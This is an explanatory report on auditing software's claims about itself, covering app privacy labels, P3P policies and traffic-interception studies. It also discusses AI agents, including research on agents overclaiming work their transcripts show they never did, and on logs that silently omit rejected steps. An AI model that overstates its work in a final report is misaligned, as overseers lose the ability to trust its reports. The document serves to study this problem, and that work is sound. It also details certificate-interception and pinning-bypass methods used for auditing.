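# Checking software's self-descriptions against its actual behavior, from trackers to AI agents

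## What software says about itself and how a statement can be checked

Most software comes with an account of what it does with data. A phone app has a privacy policy and a short summary on its store page, a website has a consent banner, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) finishes its work with a report. These are self-descriptions, which are statements by software, or by the people who make or run it, about what the software does. Because whoever makes such a statement usually has something to hide or sell, journalists, academics and regulators have developed ways to compare these statements with the software's behavior. They compare documents with each other, read network traffic, examine code, run programs in closed environments and ask for access to company servers.

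A case from January 2021 shows how an app's statement about itself can be checked. The month before, Apple had begun requiring a privacy label, a short summary of an app's data practices, from every developer who submitted a new app or an update to its App Store. The developer of the game Satisfying Slime Simulator declared that it collected no data, which earned it a blue check mark. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tested the game with Privacy Pro, a program that logs and blocks an app's connections to data-collecting companies. Patrick Jackson, chief technology officer of the firm that makes Privacy Pro, analyzed it further, according to PhoneArena's *Some iOS app developers appear to be posting misleading App Privacy Labels*. The game was sending Facebook, Google and the analytics company GameAnalytics the phone's advertising identifier, battery level, free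 storage space, volume setting and general location, according to AppleInsider's *Many App Store 'nutrition labels' have false information, report says*. MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021) adds the game-software company Unity to the recipients and quotes the labels' fine print: "this information has not been verified by Apple." Apple replied that it conducts routine audits and can reject updates or remove apps whose developers do not correct their labels.

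A slime game can run without any of this data. According to Fortune (2020), such traffic usually occurs because many apps, especially free games, contain code from the advertising industry that gathers data unrelated to anything the app does. That code typically arrives in a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made functions that a developer builds into an app. The SDK's maker is a third party, meaning a company other than the one whose app the person is using. A tracker is a third party's code or server that collects data about users for advertising or analytics. The advertising identifier makes the data valuable to the companies behind trackers because it is the same in every app on the phone, which lets them recognize one person across many apps. Details such as battery level and free storage can, in combination, help to tell one phone from another even without the identifier.

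Apple requires an app's privacy label to cover the practices of any partner whose code is in the app, so developers have to vouch for code that someone else wrote. They often know those practices only from the partner's own documentation. Unity, for example, publishes data-practice pages for its services so that developers can fill in their labels. An error or omission in those pages can end up in the labels of games that use the services, so a false label alone is poor evidence that anyone lied.

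### The kinds of self-description and their authors

| Self-description | Who writes it | A typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | The company that runs the app or site | We share data only with our service providers |
| Privacy label | The app's developer | This app collects no data |
| Consent notice | The operator of the app or site, sometimes together with the maker of the phone's operating system | This app would like to track you; allow or refuse |
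| Tool description | The author of a tool that an AI agent can use | This tool only reads files |
| Agent log | The software that runs the agent | The agent opened this file at 10:02 |
| Agent's final report | The language model | I reviewed every file in the folder |
| Operator's public statement | The organization that deploys the agent | A person approves every external email |

Even a single game can come with several privacy policies. Unity's *Game Player and App User Privacy Policy* applies to people who play games that other studios made with Unity's services, many of whom have presumably never heard of Unity. The label on the store page is supposed to combine all of this information, but the stores leave that work to the developer. Google reviews what developers submit for its version of the label, the Data Safety section, but tells them that it cannot determine on their behalf how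 they handle user data.

Consent notices are unusual because the device can enforce part of what they promise. When an iPhone user refuses an app's request to track them, the operating system withholds the advertising identifier, whether or not the developer is honest. The rest of the promise depends on the developer. Fowler said in a radio interview published by Michigan Public (2022) that the "ask app not to track" button does not really stop an app from taking other data that could identify the user.

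The remaining rows concern AI agents. A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for a specific action, such as opening a particular file or sending an email. Software called the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives Claude Code, the company's coding product, as an example of a harness. People call the model and the harness together "the agent".

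An AI model can read a tool's description before calling the tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive. These markings are only hints, and the protocol's maintainers warn that a tool marked as read-only can still delete files. Under the standard, software on the user's side must therefore distrust the markings unless they come from a trusted source. A tool with no markings counts as potentially destructive.

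The harness usually writes the log while the agent works. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how that log can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. One widely used harness accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, then saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection. Every line in the record is true, but a reader cannot tell that anything is missing.

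The model writes the final report, which can differ from the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define overclaiming as an agent reporting work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The log is better evidence than the report because the harness, not the model, writes it as a matter of routine. But the harness is also part of the system being checked. A record is independent if neither the software nor the team operating it controls whoever or whatever writes it.

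Operators' public statements are the broadest of these. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses "A person approves every external email" as its running example. This statement is hard to check, though it sounds precise. It leaves unclear whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, and whether one approval can cover a batch of ten emails. It also specifies no period and no record to check it against.

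### Access, transmission and storage

A claim about data can concern what the software accessed, what it transmitted or what somebody stored. These events leave traces in different places.

Evidence of what software accessed is on the device where it ran. If an agent reports that it reviewed every file in a folder, the report can be checked against its tool calls and the text they returned. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched once a tool call has returned to the model at least one line that occurs in no other file; a filename in a command is not enough. This test is lenient, since one line out of a thousand is enough to pass, and it establishes exposure to the file, not a careful reading. Phones can provide similar evidence because an app has to ask the operating system for the user's contacts or location, and the system can record the request. If an app reads the contact list but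 never sends it anywhere, network traffic will not show the access.

Sending data leaves a trace, as in the slime game. Someone who watches a phone's connections can see which servers it contacts and when. Seeing the content is harder because most apps now encrypt their connections. The app and the server agree on secret keys, so anyone in between, such as the owner of the Wi-Fi network, sees scrambled data. An auditor can often get around this on a test phone by routing the traffic through a program that can read it.

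Ordinary encryption in transit protects data from eavesdroppers on its way to a company's server, but the company can still read the data because its server decrypts everything it receives. End-to-end encryption is stronger. Google's explanation for Android users is that only the sender and the recipient can read the data, so two friends can exchange messages that the company carrying them cannot read. A developer who promises that data is "encrypted in transit" has not promised end-to-end encryption.

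Storage can take place on the phone, but the storage people worry about is mostly on a company's server. Anthropic's guide gives an example from agent testing. An agent may tell a customer that a flight has been booked, but the actual outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A tester can easily check this because the tester owns the database, but outside a test the company owns it. If an app's maker promises to delete location data after thirty days, an outsider can watch the data leave the phone but can't follow it any further. Google acknowledges this limit in its instructions to developers: "Only you possess all the information required to complete the Data safety form."

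Everyday privacy language blurs these distinctions, especially the verb "collect". Fowler's test showed that data left the phone, but on a strict reading data is "collected" only if somebody keeps it, and traffic cannot show that. In this case the gap between sending and collecting is small, because the recipients' business involves keeping such data. Unity now lists the advertising identifier among the data that its analytics SDK collects. The gap is wider for Match 3D, another game in the same test. Its label placed its data under "data not linked to you", while the game sent an identifier for Fowler's phone to more than a dozen companies. The traffic shows that those companies could have linked the data to a person, but not whether any of them did, which depends on what happened on their servers. The developer still changed the label to "data used to track you".

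### Contradicted, supported, undecidable

Checking a claim against the available records can lead to one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show it is false, supported if they show it is true, and undecidable if they cannot settle it. Zhao defines these verdicts formally for claims about agents, and asks auditors to agree on the claim's scope and on which records will decide it before they look at any evidence.

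A claim that software never does something is easier to refute than to support. For example, "we never send your location to advertisers" covers every user, every version of the app, every setting and every moment. One authentic capture of the app sending a location to an advertising company refutes it, however many earlier sessions showed no such transfer. The observer does have to be sure that this app sent the data, not another program on the same phone, and that the recipient is what it appears to be.

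Clean sessions build up evidence for the claim much more slowly. Suppose an app sends the location in one session out of a hundred, at random. A tester who runs twenty sessions has about an 82 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing nothing. To get the chance of missing it below 5 percent, the tester needs roughly 300 sessions. This is the easier case, because every session has the same chance of revealing the behavior. If the app sends the location only after a purchase, only in some countries, or only once it has been installed for a week, a tester who never creates those conditions will see nothing, however many sessions they run. Agents add another difficulty because the same agent can behave differently from one run of a task to the next.

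Such a claim can still be supported if it is narrowed and checked against a record that would show any exception. In Zhao's example, every external email from a firm has to pass through a mail gateway that the agent does not control. If the gateway's log for March is complete, and a separate server holds a person's prior approval for each of the agent's emails in the log, these records support the claim that a person approved all the agent's external emails that month. The records cover every case, so nobody has to extrapolate from a sample.

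By contrast, one reliable trace is enough to support a claim that something did happen, such as "I opened the file." To refute the claim, an auditor must show that no such trace exists in a record that would certainly contain one, which requires knowing that the record is complete. If an agent's log is missing an entry, an honest report could look like an overclaim.

An undecidable verdict should count neither for nor against the statement being checked. If a server's log for the relevant hour is lost, the auditor can't tell whether anyone gave an approval during that hour. Zhao would have the auditor name the missing record when reporting the verdict, so that the operator knows what to keep next time.

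## Comparing privacy labels with privacy policies

The easiest way to check a self-description is to compare it with another one. If a developer says on the store page that an app collects no data, but writes in the privacy policy that it collects email addresses, at least one statement is wrong or badly worded. Anyone can find the conflict without installing the app, and software can make the comparison for hundreds of thousands of apps.

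### P3P, a privacy label for websites

Standardized privacy summaries are older than app stores. In the 1990s, American regulators and companies expected websites to post privacy policies and visitors to read them, but hardly any visitors did. Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, cites an estimate that reading each visited site's policy once a year would take a person 244 hours. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, spent five years developing a remedy, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), and published it in 2002. A site that used P3P described its data practices in a fixed vocabulary that browsers could read. Users set their preferences once, and the browser compared them with each site's description.

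P3P also had a shortened form, the compact policy, which was a string of three- and four-character codes that a site sent with a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser, often to recognize the visitor later. The code FIN, for example, stood for financial information. Microsoft's Internet Explorer read these codes and, by default, rejected third-party cookies that came without a compact policy or whose policy described collecting identifying data without giving the user a choice. A rejected cookie could break parts of a site, so administrators had good reason to send codes that the browser would accept, and the browser could not test whether the codes were true.

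By January 2002, someone had already proposed that a site could get around the filter by sending an acceptable compact policy with one extra code that meant, in effect, "just kidding". Internet Explorer would ignore the extra code. Cranor (2002), a co-author of the standard, objected on a P3P mailing list that unknown codes do not change what a policy means. The site would still be making a statement about its practices, and many people thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would consider the trick deceptive.

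Eight years later, Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites for *Token Attempt* (2010). They looked for errors that can be found without knowing how a site behaves: nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradict each other. For instance, a site might declare both that users can see all the identifying data it holds about them and that they can see none of it. About a third of the sites (11,176) had at least one such error, including 21 of the 100 most visited sites and 134 sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe.

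Some of these errors were clearly typos, such as TIA for TAI. But thousands of sites had identical invalid policies, which matched published advice for getting past Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Leon and colleagues found that 98 percent of the invalid policies left the cookies unblocked at the default setting. That figure alone does not prove intent, because under P3P's rules, leaving out a code counts as declaring that the site does not engage in the practice, so even a careless omission made a site look better.

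The true error rate must have been higher, because a compact policy can follow every rule and still be false. An earlier study compared the full P3P policies of 21 popular sites with their ordinary written policies and found conflicts at all 21. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the FTC had not acted against anyone over a deceptive one. Adoption was also limited. *P3P Deployment on Websites*, by Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, found P3P on 10 percent of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21 percent for shopping searches. The consortium closed the P3P working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part.

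### What Apple and Google ask developers to declare

Google's Data Safety section became compulsory in July 2022, about a year and a half after Apple's label. Both stores build the label from a form where the developer selects data types from a list, such as precise location or search history, and gives a purpose for each. The two forms look alike, but Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* and Google's instructions to developers define the key terms differently.

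| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "collect" | Sending data off the device so that the developer or a partner can access it for longer than the request requires | Sending data off the device |
| Passing data to other companies | No separate "share" category. "Tracking" means linking data with other companies' data for advertising, or giving it to a data broker | "Share" means transferring data to a third party |
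| Data used for one request, then discarded | No declaration needed | The developer declares it, but the store does not show it to users |
| Main exemptions | Occasional, optional submissions such as feedback forms; some financial services and health research | For sharing: service providers, legal requests, transfers the user requested or agreed to, anonymized data. For collection: end-to-end encrypted data |

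Google illustrates the rule on discarded data with a weather app that sends the phone's location to a server, which keeps the location in memory only until it has returned the forecast. The developer must declare this on Google's form, but the store page will not show it. Apple's form does not require the developer to declare it. An app can therefore send out its user's location all day and still have an accurate label that shows no location data. Apple also lets developers declare only approximate location if they receive a precise location but make it less precise before storing it.

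Google's exemption for service providers, which are companies that process data for the developer and under its instructions, probably hides more transfers. A developer can send a record of every tap to an outside analytics company on these terms and still declare that the app shares no data, although it must declare the data as collected. A transfer also doesn't count as sharing if users agree to it after a prominent notice inside the app, but people reading the store page before installing the app haven't yet seen that notice.

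Even the security claims may not be literally true. A developer may display the badge for letting users request deletion when users have no way to request it, as long as the app's data is automatically deleted or anonymized within 90 days.

A label can also list more data than the app collects from a particular user without being false. Both stores ask for one label that covers every version of the app, every country and every type of user. If only the free version contains advertising code, people who paid will still see that code's data collection on the label. So an auditor who finds an app sending less data than its label lists has not shown that the label is wrong.

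### What the comparisons found

Mozilla (2023) compared the Google labels and privacy policies of the 20 most popular free apps and 20 most popular paid apps. It graded 16 of the 40 "Poor", meaning major discrepancies, and 15 "Needs Improvement". Six received an "OK" because their labels closely matched their policies, and three had no completed form. TikTok and Twitter declared on their labels that they did not share personal data with third parties, but their policies listed advertisers and internet providers among the recipients.

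Mozilla called the labels false or misleading, and they were certainly misleading for anyone deciding whether to install TikTok. It is harder to tell whether they also broke Google's rules, because the exemptions allow a label to leave out transfers that the policy has to mention. Mozilla criticized the service-provider exemption as a loophole. Labels and policies can also differ because a label describes a single app, while companies tend to write one policy for all their products, broad enough to permit things they may never do.

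Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, made the same kind of comparison for 474,669 iPhone apps. They trained language models to recognize statements about data collection in the apps' privacy policies and compared the results with Apple's labels. For 228,000 apps, almost half, the policy suggested that the app collected more data linked to the user's identity than its label showed. Of the apps labeled "Data Not Collected", 97 percent had a policy that indicated some collection.

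Some of those 97 percent of labels may still be accurate. Ali and colleagues point to policy templates and confusion about Apple's definitions as possible causes of the mismatches. The developer of a simple calculator might copy a standard policy covering names, email addresses and cookies that the app never handles, which would make the policy wrong rather than the label. Both documents can also be true under Apple's definition, for example when the policy says the server receives users' internet addresses and the label omits them because the server discards them after each request. Ali and colleagues sensibly suggest using their system as a first check to warn developers that a label may be wrong.

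The largest study of Google's labels, *Unpacking Privacy Labels* by Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, checked whether each label was consistent with itself and with the permissions the app requests from the phone, rather than with privacy policies. It analyzed 1.1 million apps with at least 1,000 downloads, using ten snapshots of the Play Store taken between June 2022 and May 2023. Forty percent of apps declared that they neither collected nor shared data but did encrypt it in transit. In 11.5 percent of apps, the developer declared collecting or sharing precise location, although the app never asks for permission to use the phone's location. Leon and colleagues had found similar oddities when they checked compact policies in much the same way.

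Khandelwal and colleagues found signs of both under- and over-reporting. They took 15,000 of the most popular apps whose labels showed no sharing, searched their code for known SDKs, and found at least one for advertising or analytics in 42 percent. This is weaker evidence of under-reporting than the clear evidence they took it to be, since an SDK may be inactive or its maker may qualify as a service provider. The signs of over-reporting came from more than 3,500 apps that listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data they collected. One was Workplace, Meta's app for communication within companies, whose label gave the same six purposes for users' text messages and their music files.

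A smaller study, *An Empirical Analysis of Google Play Data Safety Disclosures* (Aljedaani, 2026), compared the labels of 41 popular mobile games, 21 of them aimed at children, with permissions and other clues in the app files rather than with privacy policies. The labels and files agreed on device identifiers for 87.8 percent of the games but disagreed on location for 56.1 percent. Children's games did not differ significantly from the others, although with about 20 games in each group the study could have detected only a large difference. As with the SDKs, a mismatch is only a reason to look further, because Google does not require developers to declare data that an app has permission to read but never sends.

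### Why labels go wrong

Many developers do not know what the SDKs in their apps do, or do not think it is their responsibility. Khandelwal and colleagues emailed developers whose labels looked inconsistent or had changed significantly. They received 889 usable replies and analyzed 225 of them. One developer used AdMob, Google's advertising SDK, but declared no data collection "since I am not the one doing it". Under Google's rules, data sent by an SDK counts as data collected by the app. Another developer had built an app with AppsGeyser, a service for making apps without much programming, and could not find out what code it had added. AppsGeyser gave at least one customer a ready-made file of answers to upload to Google's form.

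The forms themselves cause further errors. At one company, an administrator whose first language was not English misunderstood the word "ephemerally" and gave the wrong answer. Another developer, whose app kept everything on the phone, found no option for that and ticked "encrypted in transit" instead. Misunderstandings like this could explain some of the labels that declare encryption but no data.

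Developers who know their apps well can still have trouble labeling the data they collect, according to *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026), which surveyed 41 Android developers and analyzed 172 online discussions among developers. The surveyed developers were mostly confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but much less confident about translating it into Google's categories. More than a third did not sort their data into the categories at all.

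Labels also go out of date. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding iOS Privacy Nutrition Labels*, recorded the labels of all 1.4 million apps in the US App Store every week from April to November 2021. At the end, 51.6 percent still had no label, since Apple asks for one only when a developer submits a new app or an update. Of the apps that got their first label in April, 43.4 percent released an update in the following months, but only 5.8 percent changed the label. Most updates probably don't change data collection, so this gap does not prove that the labels were wrong.

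*Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern over a longer period. By October 2022, 70.1 percent of the apps it tracked had a label, and of more than a million labeled apps only 18,698 had changed theirs. Some developers also appear to choose "Data Not Collected" because it is the quickest answer, with no purposes to fill in. When developers had to add a label to release an update, 50 percent chose it, compared with 41 percent of those who added a label voluntarily.

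On Google's store, some developers have the opposite incentive. Several told Khandelwal and colleagues that Google objects when a label leaves something out but not when it lists too much, so declaring everything is safest. One said that his app collected nothing, but that Google would not publish it until he declared that it did. Others kept changing their answers until Google accepted the form, or reused a form that had passed before. These developers may know that their labels are inaccurate, but they aim to satisfy a reviewer rather than to fool users.

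The replies don't show how many developers lie, since a developer who had lied on a form would be unlikely to admit it to a stranger. The direction of the errors is more informative, because someone who wants to mislead users has reason to hide data collection, not to invent it. Over the year that Khandelwal and colleagues watched, about 44,000 apps went from declaring collection to declaring none, and about 45,000 went the other way. Some of these switches reflect real changes in the apps, such as adding or removing advertising. The rest look more like confusion than a general attempt to conceal. Some of the under-reporting may still be deliberate, but this is rarely possible to prove from documents alone. The copied P3P policies were an unusually clear case, because their only use was to get past the browser's filter.

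### What the stores verify

Google forbids developers to give misleading information about their data practices, but tells them that its review "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their declarations. It may still notice some discrepancies, and can then require a correction, block updates or remove the app. One developer showed Khandelwal and colleagues a notice in which Google reported detecting data leaving the phone that the label did not list. Google also offers a separate badge for apps that pass an independent security review. The developer pays for that review, and it may not cover whether the label is accurate.

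Apple describes the labels as "self-reported by the developer" in *About privacy information on the App Store*, a help page for users. Balash and colleagues say that Apple does not validate the labels, although Apple mentioned routine audits in response to the Washington Post test.

Khedkar and colleagues misreport one of Google's yearly enforcement figures. They write that in 2024 Google "unpublished" more than 1.3 million apps for excessive data collection. In its own review of that year, Google says only that it stopped 1.3 million apps from getting more access to sensitive user data than they needed. An app that has to give up its access to the contact list, for example, can stay in the store. Google separately reports that it kept 2.36 million apps out of the store that year for violating its policies, which cover much more than privacy.

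Google's numbers for 2025 are much lower. It says it prevented 255,000 apps from getting excessive access and kept 1.75 million out of the store. Google sees the 1.75 million figure as a sign that its defenses discourage bad actors, but it does not explain why the number of apps prevented from getting excessive access fell by about 80 percent. In neither yearly review does Google report how many labels it found to be false or made developers correct, so the figures can't be used to judge how well it polices labels.

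### When both documents are wrong

A mismatch between a label and a policy does not show which is wrong, and a match is only weak evidence that either is accurate. Mozilla gave Candy Crush Saga and Subway Surfers its best grade because their labels closely matched their policies, without testing what either game sends. A developer who does not know that an SDK transmits the phone's location, or who wants to hide it, will leave it out of both documents. The maker of Satisfying Slime Simulator declared on its label that the game collected no data, but the game sent the phone's advertising identifier to Facebook and Google. A privacy policy that repeated this false claim would have matched the label perfectly.

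## Comparing declarations with network traffic

Fowler caught Satisfying Slime Simulator by recording what the game sent. Researchers can now run this kind of test on thousands of apps. They plant recognizable fake data on a phone, record what each app transmits, and compare that with what the developer declared.

Network traffic is well suited to checking privacy labels because neither app store counts data as collected until it leaves the phone. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lalaine* that many earlier Android studies counted data as leaked as soon as an app had read it.

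### A traffic audit, step by step

Suppose a recipe app's label on Google Play declares that it collects no data, although the app asks users for an email address to save their favorites. A tester prepares a phone with honey data, fake personal data distinctive enough to recognize in network traffic. It might include a contact with a random name, an odd name for the phone, and an email address never used before. A common name could appear in the traffic by chance, but a random string almost certainly came from this phone. The tester also writes down values they can't choose, such as the phone's serial number.

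Next, the tester has to intercept the traffic between the app and its servers. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the server's name to its encryption key. The phone checks that an authority on its trusted list signed the certificate. The tester creates a private authority, adds it to that list, and routes the phone's connections through a proxy, a program on a nearby computer. For every server the app tries to reach, the proxy produces a certificate signed by the tester's authority, and the phone accepts it. The app now has an encrypted connection to the proxy, which opens a second one to the real server and can read the data it passes between them. By default, apps built for Android 7 or later ignore authorities added by the phone's owner, so testers usually have to modify the app or take full control of the phone (called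 rooting on Android and jailbreaking on an iPhone).

The tester then installs the recipe app, signs up with the planted address and uses the app for a few minutes. Other programs on the phone also send data, which can end up in the recording. The paper *mopri* (2026), which describes a framework for testing apps, calls this problem traffic mixing. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) audited Android apps from the Spanish store and avoided traffic mixing by sending only the tested app's connections through the proxy.

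Even after decryption, much of the recording is not plain text. One of the recipe app's requests is compressed, and part of its content is in base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. Moran and colleagues' software tries the usual decompression formats, decodes base64 and hexadecimal text, and splits the result into named fields.

A search for the planted address still finds nothing, because the app sent only the address's SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same string, but there is no practical way to reverse the calculation. The tester can instead hash the planted address and search for the result. They have to guess how the app prepared the address, since a single capital letter changes the whole hash, and they also try other common hash functions. Moran and colleagues searched for hashed values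 and found a hash of the phone's build number in nine requests.

Hashing an email address does not make it anonymous. Two companies that hold the address will compute the same hash, so they can match their records on that person without exchanging the address. This makes hashed addresses useful for advertising.

The tester also has to find out who received the hash. Ad blockers use public lists such as EasyList and EasyPrivacy, which contain thousands of advertising and tracking domains. Registration records or a company's documentation can identify others. A domain's owner is not always the recipient. For example, a request to amazonaws.com goes to a computer that Amazon rents out, and the customer could be anyone. In this example, the domain belongs to an advertising network.

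The captured traffic therefore contradicts the recipe app's label. Google's exemption for end-to-end encryption does not apply, because the advertising network can read the hash. The same capture would be slightly weaker evidence against an Apple label, because the network might have discarded the hash after answering the request. The label would very probably still be false, because the network has little reason to discard the hash, but proving it would require access to the network's servers.

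### One minute on 1,687 iPhone apps

For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) tested 1,687 apps, the most popular in 22 categories of the German App Store. They prepared a jailbroken iPhone with 18 pieces of honey data, including a contact, a text message, a calendar entry, the phone's name, its location and its serial number. Software installed each app, granted it most permissions (but not camera, microphone or tracking), opened it, and recorded its traffic for one minute while nobody touched the screen. After removing requests to Apple and those the phone makes when idle, they had 51,232 requests, about 30 per app.

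Only five of the 18 items appeared in the traffic: the phone's name, its local network address, its location, its operating system version, and the name of the Wi-Fi network. At least 276 apps, or 16 percent, sent data missing from their labels. Most of these cases involve the operating system version, which Koch and colleagues reasonably place under Apple's diagnostics category but which many developers may consider too trivial to declare. More seriously, 35 apps sent location without declaring it, according to the paper's charts, and eight of them had labels declaring no data collection.

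Koch and colleagues also found 282 apps sending the advertising identifier, 70 of which had not declared collecting identifiers for tracking. The identifier was all zeros because the tester had not allowed tracking, so iOS withheld the real value. Still, the developers had shipped code that tried to use it. Apple could find such apps easily, since iOS handles every request for the identifier.

The 16 percent is a lower bound on the share of apps that send undeclared data. Of the 1,687 apps, 641 had no label to violate, and the share among labeled apps is about 27 percent. Each app ran for one minute without being touched, and many apps get no further than a login screen or a consent notice in that time. Koch and colleagues searched only for plain text, so they would have missed the hashed address in the recipe example. Some apps can also detect that a phone is jailbroken. Seven displayed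 a message about it, and others may have sent less data without showing one. But 16 percent is not strictly a lower bound on false labels, because some recipients may have discarded the data after answering the request, and Apple's definition allows apps to leave such data undeclared.

Ali and colleagues added a small traffic test to their comparison of labels and policies. They opened popular iPhone apps whose labels and policies disagreed about advertising or tracking, such as PayPal, Discord and McDonald's, and compared the domains the apps contacted with public lists of trackers. The paper gives the number of apps as 30 in some places and 39 in others. The apps contacted many trackers, most prominently those of Facebook and Google, but Ali and colleagues caution that the results do not represent the App Store. Contacting a tracker is also weaker evidence than sending a planted value.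 In Koch and colleagues' test, 1,188 apps contacted at least one known tracker, more than four times as many as sent undeclared data.

The choice of apps also affects the highest reported rate of inaccurate Apple privacy labels. According to Ali and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues analyzed 5,102 iPhone apps and found that 67 percent failed to disclose their data collection accurately. The rate for all apps is probably lower, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose apps that used sensitive phone functions or had labels that conflicted with their privacy policies.

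### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Two other audits cover apps that handle unusually sensitive data. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri et al., 2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks its wearer's eyes and hands. *What's on Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu et al., 2026) tested Android apps for mental health and life coaching.

| Audit | Apps run | How they ran | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
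| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 iPhone apps | One minute, untouched | 276 sent data missing from their labels |
| Moran and colleagues | 2,611 Android apps | Two minutes untouched, then three minutes of random taps | 188 of 2,441 with labels sent undeclared data; 491 of 2,187 with usable policies sent data missing from the policy |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | 20 minutes of automated exploration | 188 sent data missing from the label, the policy or a declaration file inside the app |
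| Georgiou and colleagues | 20 mental health and coaching apps | A person used the main features | 19 contacted a tracker missing from the policy |

The rates range from 8 to 95 percent, largely because the researchers counted different things. Moran and colleagues found a rate almost three times as high for policies as for labels, but their comparison with policies covered more types of data. Two of these, the phone's model and build number, account for more than 95 percent of the undeclared items. Android's standard networking code puts both in a header sent with ordinary web requests, so many developers probably don't know they are sending them. Officials who write app policies may not think of them either, which may help explain why the audit found omissions in the policies of 49.5 percent of public-sector apps, such as those of Spanish cities and regions, compared with 15.1 percent of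 popular commercial apps. Precise location appeared in only 172 of the 47,802 requests that contained personal data.

Xiong and colleagues' software classified data mostly by the names of fields in each request, rather than by searching for planted values. A field called "user_id", for example, counted as a user identifier. This method can test many apps quickly, but the result depends on how the software classifies each field. Of the ten developers who replied to the researchers, four disputed the classifications or the reported transmissions. One argued that a code for measuring which advertisement led to an installation is not a device identifier. Others thought that broad categories such as "diagnostics" already covered the data. Apple, however, reproduced the researchers' findings. None of the violations involved raw readings from the headset's sensors, which its operating system mostly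 keeps from apps.

Georgiou and colleagues' figure of 19 out of 20 apps makes the problem look worse than it is, because EU law lets a company list categories of recipients instead of naming each one, and the researchers' list of trackers includes tools that only report crashes. A more informative finding is that 14 of the 20 apps contacted a company that shows advertisements or measures their success. One was the meditation app Aura, which assures new users that their answers are "private and will not be shared." The app contacted Facebook and Google's advertising service, among others. The researchers did not record what data each company received, so their results don't show whether Aura kept its promise.

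In *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*, Alomar, Reardon and colleagues (2025) tested 7,377 Android apps aimed at children after Google and Apple had tightened their rules. Far fewer apps than in the past sent personal data without a parent's verified consent, and more encrypted what they sent. But developers who had set up SDKs incorrectly still had inaccurate labels. Branding is a poor guide to how careful an app is. Information Age's *Experts raise privacy concerns over school-approved apps* reports on a study that found gaps between stated commitments and behavior in 76 percent of apps aimed at children and 67 percent of general educational apps.

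### What a clean recording is worth

If an app makes a transmission in a fraction *p* of its sessions, the probability of not observing it in *n* independent test sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a transmission that occurs in 1 in 100 sessions, testers need about 300 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of observing it, since 0.99^300 is about 5 percent. If users open the app a million times a day, such a transmission happens about 10,000 times a day.

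If a transmission happens in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of missing it in all *n* sessions of a test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, a tester can set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*p*, so a transmission that happens once in 1,000 sessions takes about 3,000 sessions to catch. After *n* clean sessions, the tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only transmissions that happen in more than about 3/*n* of sessions.

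The large audits generally ran each app once. For a single session, the exact formula rules out only transmissions that happen in more than 95 percent of sessions. An app that sends the user's location every other time it opens has an even chance of passing. These audits are therefore good evidence against the apps they caught but provide little evidence in favor of the others. Repeating the tests enough times would be slow. Running 300 five-minute sessions for each of Moran and colleagues' 2,611 apps would take their three phones about two and a half years.

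The formula also assumes independent sessions. Opening an app 300 times on one phone, with one account in one country, does not meet this condition, so it helps to vary the phone, account and location and to reinstall the app between sessions. Repeating sessions also won't reveal a transmission that the tester never triggers. In Xiong and colleagues' trial on 50 apps, five made requests only when software was operating them, so more idle sessions with such apps would probably reveal nothing.

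### What the method misses

Some apps use certificate pinning, which means they contain a copy of the certificate or key they expect from their server and refuse any other. This protects users from attackers with forged certificates but also blocks the tester's proxy. Pinning is more common in some samples of apps than in others. Xiong and colleagues saw no sign of it in the 50 apps they examined most closely, while Georgiou and colleagues could decrypt the traffic of only 8 of their 20 apps.

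Testers can often remove the check from the app's file or use a tool such as Frida to disable it while the app runs. According to *mopri*, they can also copy the encryption keys, or the readable data itself, from the phone's encryption library without changing the app's own logic. But the therapy app Wysa includes a protection library that detects Frida and shuts the app down. Georgiou and colleagues recorded Wysa's traffic without decrypting it, as they did for the 11 other apps that blocked the proxy. These recordings can show that an app contacts an undeclared recipient, but not whether it sends undeclared data.

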